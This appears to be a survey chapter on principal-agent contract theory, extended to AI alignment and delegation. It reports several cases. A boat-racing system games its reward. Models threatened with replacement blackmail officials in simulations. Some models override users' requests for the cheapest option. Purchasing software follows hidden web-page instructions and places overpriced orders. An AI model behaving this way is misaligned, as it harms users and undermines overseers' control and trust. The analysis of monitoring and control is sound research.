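The Zurich agents who gave up points, the callers who never cheated and the sellers in the contract experiment who paid to punish a stingy price all behaved less selfishly than standard models assume. Critics had already questioned that assumption on other grounds. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that agency theory focuses too much on workers who shirk and neglects employers who exploit them. He also thought that how selfish people are depends on how organisations treat them, so a theory that takes selfishness as given leaves out something managers can change.

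Perrow's first point applies better to the models of the 1970s than to later ones. In the theory of implicit contracts, firms break their promises whenever doing so is profitable, and in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, employers may falsely accuse workers to keep the workers' deposits. His second point is harder to answer, because most models do hold preferences fixed.

In 2005 the management scholar Sumantra Ghoshal took the argument further, claiming that business schools make managers less trustworthy by teaching that managers can't be trusted, and that close supervision creates the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Falk and Kosfeld's experiment shows how this could happen, though replications suggest that the effect is usually modest. An hour-long experiment can't detect a lasting change in people's character, which would be more serious.

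Stewardship theory, which Lex Donaldson, James Davis and others developed in the 1990s, assumes that managers want their organisation to succeed. Agency theorists tend to recommend that someone other than the chief executive chair the board, but stewardship theory implies that splitting the roles only hinders a devoted manager. In 1998 Dan Dalton and colleagues combined the results of 31 studies and found no meaningful relationship between splitting the roles and companies' financial performance. This supports neither theory, although it may only mean that companies choose the arrangement that suits their own managers.

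Economists' main reply is that self-interest is one assumption about preferences, and a model can use others. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak (2005) studied agents who care about an organisation's mission. Suppose a project is worth 80 to a charity if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. The effort needed to succeed with probability *e* costs the agent 50*e*². Success is worth *m* to him, in addition to any bonus *b*, so he chooses *e* so that 100*e* = *b* + *m*. If he has no savings and poor alternatives, the charity's best bonus is (80 − *m*)/2.

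| Agent's own value for success, *m* | Best bonus | Chance of success | Charity's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| 40 | 20 | 60% | 36 |
| 80 | 0 | 80% | 64 |

The charity gains much more from a committed agent and pays him a smaller bonus. Besley and Ghatak conclude that matching people to missions they believe in can replace some incentive pay. Weak incentives in charities and public services therefore needn't be a sign of bad management.

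This reply makes the theory more accurate but also harder to refute. If an economist can explain any flat wage by assuming a large enough *m*, flat wages can't count as evidence against the theory. Testing it requires measuring the agent's motivation separately. Jeffrey Carpenter and Erick Gong did this during the 2012 American presidential election. They asked students about their politics weeks in advance, then randomly assigned them to prepare letters for one of the two campaigns, with or without a piece rate. Students prepared far more letters for the candidate they supported. The piece rate made the most difference to those working for the candidate they opposed.

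## Contracts for agents whose options, beliefs or aims are unknown, 2015 to 2026

Besley and Ghatak's charity has to know how much its agent values success in order to set the right bonus. Most of the earlier models assume that the principal knows even more. She may not see what the agent does, but she knows every action he could take, how much effort each would take and how likely each is to succeed. Real principals seldom know this much. A shop owner can think of a few ways to run her shop, and the manager she hires may know others.

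### A guarantee against unknown actions

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studied a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions. Both are risk-neutral, and pay can't be negative. The principal judges each contract by the lowest expected profit it could earn her, whatever else the agent can do.

Suppose she knows of one action, which yields 1 on average and costs the agent 0.25. If she pays him a share alpha of the output, this action would leave him with alpha − 0.25. He will do something else only if it leaves him with at least as much. No action costs him less than nothing, so his pay must average at least alpha − 0.25. His pay is alpha times the output, so the output must average at least 1 − 0.25/alpha, and she keeps at least

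(1 − alpha)(1 − 0.25/alpha).

| Alpha | Her guaranteed average gain | Her gain if he has only the known action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The guarantee is highest at an alpha of 1/2, where it equals 0.25. She would get exactly that if the agent also had an effortless action that produced 0.5 on average, which is just enough for him to choose it over the known action. In general, if the known action yields *m* at a cost of *c*, the best alpha is √(*c*/*m*) and the guarantee is (√*m* − √*c*)². A high-cost action is a poor basis for a guarantee, even if it creates a larger surplus. An action that yields 2 at a cost of 1.2 has a surplus of 0.8, compared with 0.75 for the first action, but guarantees her only 0.10.

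A bonus for reaching a target can leave the principal with nothing if the agent has options she doesn't know about. Suppose the action she knows about yields 0 or 2 with equal probability, and she pays a bonus of 1 whenever output is at least 1. If the agent takes that action, she keeps 0.5 on average, the same as if she paid him half the output. But he may also have an effortless way to produce exactly 1 every time. He would then always collect the bonus, and she would keep nothing. Paying him half the output would still leave her with 0.5.

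Carroll proved that no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. If the agent chooses an unknown action, the principal knows only that he prefers it, so that action must pay him at least what he could net from the known one. For any curved pay rule, she can draw a straight line that lies on or above it at every output and touches it at the outputs that occur in her worst case. If she switches to the line, the known action pays him at least as much as before, so the minimum he will accept doesn't fall. On a straight line, a minimum for his average pay also sets a minimum for average output, and so for her profit. Pay is the same under both rules where they touch, so her guarantee is at least as good as before. If the line includes a fixed payment, she can drop it and gain more.

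This explanation of linear pay doesn't need an agent who adjusts his effort as results come in, as the 1987 model does, or the detailed likelihoods that made Holmström's earlier pay rule a poor match for real contracts. But it does need a very cautious principal. If she is 95% sure that the agent has only the known action, an alpha of 0.3 earns her at least 0.67 on average, while an alpha of 1/2 earns her about 0.49 if the other cases turn out as badly as possible. By choosing 1/2, she would give up a lot of money to protect herself against an action that probably doesn't exist.

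The objection is weaker when the principal has no sensible way to assign probabilities to actions she has never thought of, because she then has no probabilities with which to compute an average. The guarantee also holds whether or not she is cautious, so she can treat it as one consideration among several.

### An agent with mistaken beliefs

In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) study an agent who, unlike Carroll's, doesn't know what his own actions achieve. The incentive constraint then depends on the agent's beliefs, while the principal's wage bill depends on the actual outcomes.

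For example, suppose the bindery's repairer has no savings and could earn nothing elsewhere, so the owner pays him only a bonus for good months. Careful servicing costs him 120 and raises the chance of a good month from 20% to 80%.

| Chances he believes in, with and without care | Bonus needed | What he expects to gain | What he gains on average | Owner's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (correct) | 200 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
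| 80% and 50% | 400 | 200 | 200 | 320 |
| 100% and 20% | 150 | 30 | 0 | 120 |

A repairer who thinks care makes little difference is expensive to motivate. One who overrates his own work costs less to motivate, because part of the pay he expects is for good months that won't happen.

In the model of Yılmaz and colleagues, the principal and agent interact over several steps. At each step, the principal offers payments that depend on the state before and after the agent acts. She plans backwards from the last step. For each action, she finds the lowest payments that would make the agent choose it, given his beliefs, then picks the action that leaves her with the most. She does the same for each earlier step, taking into account what the agent believes the later steps will be worth to him.

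In simulations with randomly generated tasks, a principal who knew the agent's mistaken beliefs promised him larger payments than she would have promised an agent with correct beliefs. Yet she paid out less, because the outcomes that earned large payments happened less often than he expected. The principal was better off, and the agent earned less than he had expected.

Usually the principal would have to discover the agent's beliefs. The learning procedure starts with about 300 candidate sets of beliefs, treated as equally likely. Before each round she draws one at random, weighted by current probability, and offers the contract that would be best if it were correct. She then raises the probability of the candidates that would have led to the choices she saw. She can't learn his beliefs from the task's outcomes, since these follow the true odds.

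Over 200 rounds of three steps each, the principal reliably identified the agent's beliefs when they were among the candidates. With only one step per round she sometimes failed, because some situations rarely came up and several candidates fitted what she had seen. When his true beliefs weren't among the candidates, she never settled on an answer, but she lost less if one of the candidates was close. Small errors about his beliefs sometimes did much more harm than larger ones, presumably because an error matters only if it changes what he does.

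The principal in these simulations has big advantages because she sees every action, knows its cost to the agent and knows how the world works. The agent also never learns from experience, though a real one would eventually notice that his pay kept falling short. Yılmaz and colleagues have yet to prove how well the procedure works in general or to extend it to hidden actions.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

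Their paper is partly about delegating to artificial intelligence, where economists and computer scientists had already found a problem common to both fields. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what a system does in each situation, and training adjusts the system until it scores well. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle a group of targets and collect points without ever finishing the race.

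Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argued that a reward function is an incomplete contract, and that it is incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts between people. Designers don't think of every case, and covering more cases takes effort. No known method can train a system to pursue some goals, much as no court can verify some contract terms. They concluded that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

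Several results about human agents also apply to artificial ones. Rewarding a self-driving car strongly for speed may make it worse at accommodating other drivers, which is harder to reward, so the designer may do better with a weaker reward for speed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggested a counterpart to selling the firm to the agent. Besides being scored on its labels, software that labels photographs on a social network could earn rewards for the network's size or lose them for bad publicity. This would make some omissions from the reward less harmful, but each added measure can also be distorted.

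The analogy is weakest where human contracts rely on courts and social norms to add to what the parties wrote down. Suppose a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room knocks over a vase in its path. A person with the same contract would walk round the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that if she broke it, a court might make her pay, other employers might hear about it, and she would feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe such unwritten duties as implied terms of the contract.

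To get the same help, a robot would have to predict which actions a community would condemn and count those as losses. A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough, because breaking the vase would be acceptable if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, unless the patients considered the vase sacred. They thought that outside penalties such as damages or lost work would be hard to apply to machines, and proposed building in something that works like guilt. Even a robot that understood norms perfectly would lack private facts. The bindery's repairer, for example, could not have learned from any social rule that a music teacher rented the room next door.

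### Abilities that can be hidden but not faked

A designer who knows the reward function may still not know what a system trained on it will try to do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) assumes that the designer doesn't know the system's preferences, what it can do or how much it can find out. This doesn't require software to have desires, since on one reading its "preferences" are only a compact description of consistent choices.

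In this framework, the system first makes a report, which can be a test score, a record of past conduct or an answer to a direct question. The designer, who has committed in advance to how she will respond, then recommends a plan and sets a reward for each action. She can forbid an action by making its reward infinitely bad. The system then receives further information and acts.

Laffont and Martimort's supplier could claim either cost because the buyer had no way to test him. Abilities, however, can be tested. A translator who reads three languages can pretend to read fewer, but can't pass an exam in a fourth. Bergemann and colleagues show that a version of the revelation principle still holds, so the designer need only consider schemes that ask the system what it is and give it reason to answer truthfully and follow her recommendation.

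The earlier proof still applies because a more able system can produce any evidence that a less able one can. It could therefore pose as the less able one under any other procedure, so asking systems about their abilities directly creates no new opportunity to lie. The rewards must deter a system from misreporting its abilities, from ignoring the plan it receives, and from doing both.

How much the designer can achieve depends on what she can tie rewards to. She can reach the first best if she can measure both the action and the circumstances exactly, but rewards are useless if she can measure neither. In intermediate cases, she may know what the system did but not whether it was right for the situation, so she has to give an action the same reward in every situation.

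Training rewards also differ from wages in that they need not cost the designer anything and have no natural upper limit. Bergemann and colleagues show that if several systems hold suitably different beliefs about one another, a designer can in principle use such rewards to bring about any outcome. This result, which they offer as a benchmark, requires systems to respond to enormous rewards exactly as the theory predicts.

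### Less bias or less uncertainty

Suppose software replaces the surveyor who decided how much to spend on the bindery's roof. Like him, it can work out the right amount and would overspend by a fixed bias, but the owner no longer knows how large the bias is. The rest of the example is unchanged. Bergemann and colleagues use this model to compare two aims of training: a lower average bias (better alignment) and less uncertainty about the bias (which they call interpretability).

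If the owner lets the software spend freely, her average loss is the square of the average bias plus its variance, so a reduction in either is worth the same. She can do better with a cap on spending. Provided that no possible bias is larger than the cap itself, the best cap is

1 − √(average bias² + variance).

A menu of caps wouldn't help her. She would want a tighter cap for more biased software, but that software would make whatever report got it the looser cap. She also can't use tests of ability to tell the systems apart, because in this example every system can make every report.

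In the table, two possible biases are equally likely.

| Possible bias | Best cap | Owner's loss without a cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0 or 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.020 | 0.0154 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.0293 |
| 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.050 | 0.0332 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.0747 |
| 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.170 | 0.0726 |

Without a cap, uncertainty about the software's bias always makes the principal worse off by 0.010. With a cap, removing the uncertainty makes her better off by 0.0067 when the average bias is 0.1 and by 0.0039 when it is 0.2. At an average bias of 0.4, removing it makes her slightly worse off, because the cap limits the damage from software with a bias of 0.5, while software with a bias of 0.3 makes better use of the freedom it has.

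Bergemann and colleagues call alignment and interpretability substitutes in control but complements in value. Reducing the variance loosens the cap exactly as much as reducing the squared average bias by the same amount. But improving either alignment or interpretability is worth more when the other is already good, because the owner gives better-aligned software more freedom and then has more to lose from not knowing its bias.

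A cap can also change which software is worth building. In one illustration, more training lowers the average bias but increases the uncertainty about it. A designer who can't set a cap stops training at an average bias of about 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.11, while one who can set a cap continues to an average of about 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

The surprising result that less uncertainty can hurt depends on what "interpretability" means. The last two rows compare software whose bias is either 0.3 or 0.5 with different software whose bias is known to be 0.4. But researchers who examine a system usually hope to find out which bias it has. If the owner could learn whether it was 0.3 or 0.5, she would set a separate cap for each, and her average loss would fall from 0.0726 to 0.0687. Examining a system can't hurt her in this model, since she can always ignore what she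 finds.

### Dearer flights for richer users

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether personal AI agents, which shop and make bookings for their users, steer wealthier people towards more expensive products. They ran 325,000 trials with 13 language models. The 32 invented users, all named Alex, covered every combination of five attributes, each with two values: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood.

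Each user made the same sort of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The model could consult a profile or read emails before recommending five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. Prices were the same for everyone, so any difference in the average recommended price came from which options the model recommended. Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The table shows the gap between rich and poor users for some of the models with access to the whole profile.

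| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Such a gap could reflect good service, since rich travellers may prefer comfort and poor ones may want a cheap seat. Requests for the cheapest flight are a better test of whether a model overrides a clear instruction. Given those requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so most of the evidence of overriding comes from one model.

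Hiding the financial part of the profile nearly removed the gap for flights. Hiding other attributes usually left the gap in place and sometimes widened it. Limiting access to emails could also widen it. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a gap of $248 after opening two emails and $59 with the full inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that a model that can open only a few emails concentrates on those about money. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of such trials.

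In most of the earlier models, the agent profits from knowing something the principal doesn't. In this experiment, the user gave the language models private information, and nothing rewarded them for recommending expensive flights. When users stated a maximum price in dollars, the gap almost disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the models that improved, the problem looks mainly like a specification failure. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may take "cheapest" to mean cheap relative to the user's wealth.

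The experiment used invented users and emails, and each trial was a single exchange. The researchers left out 5 of the 39 combinations of model and product because the models had made up too many listings or prices. The experiment can't show how much real users lose, or whether they would notice and correct the recommendation.

### Whether software has interests

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that a theory of incentives has much to offer even if nothing rewarded these models for steering their users. They consider systems in which one language model divides a task among others and combines their answers. Each of the others sees material that the supervisor doesn't. The supervisor can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and reading everything would defeat the purpose of delegating.

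As with human agents, the argument also requires that the agent's goals conflict with the principal's. Rauba and colleagues point to simulations in which models threatened with replacement blackmailed officials or leaked secrets. They classify it as hidden action when a deployed model secretly works against its instructions, and as hidden information when a model conceals its aims until people trust it. Economists have studied remedies for both, including audits, screening and reputation. Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what counts as a contract with a language model, and suggest treating the model's public release as the moment of agreement.

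Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, accept that delegating to software is a principal-agent problem but deny that the software has interests of its own, much as LaCroix assumed. In their example, a manufacturer's purchasing software reads a seller's web page, which contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The software follows the instructions and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before anyone reviews them. Because the software gains nothing from the orders, they conclude that incentive pay, such as a bonus for saving money, "has no purchase" here, which leaves monitoring and limits on what the software may do.

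They also offer a simple model of how much to monitor. Let *k* be the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the basic harm from an unreviewed one, and *a* the share that goes unreviewed. If errors spread through other unreviewed actions at a rate *β*, the average cost per action is

*k*(1 − *a*) + *h* · *a*(1 + *βa*).

With a *β* of 1.5, the manufacturer should leave 78% of actions unreviewed if *h* is 0.3 times *k*, but 8% if *h* is 0.8 times *k*. If *h* is at least as large as *k*, the manufacturer should review every action. Nobody has measured these quantities for real systems, so the model supports the general pattern more than any particular figure. Darapaneni and colleagues add that losses accumulate when software delegates to other software. If each handover loses 3% of what the principal intended, ten handovers lose about 26%.

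The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Darapaneni and colleagues are right that a deployed program doesn't work harder for money. But the rewards in Bergemann and colleagues' framework can be changes in training or permissions, which affect what the software does whether or not it has preferences. The blackmail simulations are some evidence that training can also produce conflicting aims, although the experimenters set up the conflict. Hidden instructions on a web page require a different remedy, because the software's aims did not contribute to that loss.

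The relevant agent is often a company. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies a seller of AI services who privately chooses which model to use and how much effort to put in. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 to the customer. A cheap model costs the seller 1 to run and is right 60% of the time, while a better one costs 5 and is right 80% of the time. The better model adds 20 to the expected value and 4 to the seller's cost, so a seller who receives a share alpha of the value will switch to it only if alpha is at least 0.2. At that share the customer keeps 64 on average, compared with 59 if she paid just enough to cover the cost of the cheap model.

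*Contracting for LLM Delegation* finds a threshold of this kind and calibrates its model with six pairs of openly available language models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simulated buyers and sellers who learned by trial and error reached contracts close to the predicted ones. Sellers usually charge by the amount of text processed, which gives them little reason to choose well. Because the seller wants money, the standard theory applies without any assumption about the software's aims.

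### Whether software is an agent in law

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the economics of principal-agent problems and the law of agency as robust frameworks for the risks of AI agents. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, emphasizes another point in the article, that both frameworks run into difficulty when the agent isn't human.

Deborah DeMott, who prepared the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, goes further in an article forthcoming in 2026. Mik (2026) reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that DeMott regards such software as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". In law, agency is a relationship between two persons who consent to it. The agent owes the principal loyalty, accepts her control and can be liable for losses. Software isn't a person, can't consent and has no assets to pay with, however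 independently it operates.

Economists use the word more loosely, as Arrow did with his careless driver, so DeMott's argument doesn't show that their models are wrong about software. But it does affect which remedies are available. A court can't fine a program, just as the bindery owner can't collect a large penalty from a repairer with no savings. The threat of damages can influence only the people who build or use the software.

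DeMott concedes that parts of agency law might still be useful. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company is bound by what someone does in its name if the company led outsiders to believe that person had the authority. The same reasoning could bind a company to promises made through its software. Mik doubts that this is necessary, since a company is already responsible for its tools. Customers may also not see the software as someone separate from the company. In a case against Air Canada, a British Columbia tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as simply part of its website.

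Treating software as a legal agent could also have unwelcome effects. Under the law, a principal generally counts as knowing whatever her agent knows about the matters he handles for her. If software were an agent, a company might count as knowing everything its software had read or could have inferred. DeMott thinks this could simplify some lawsuits, but Mik urges caution because it is hard to establish what a neural network "knows".
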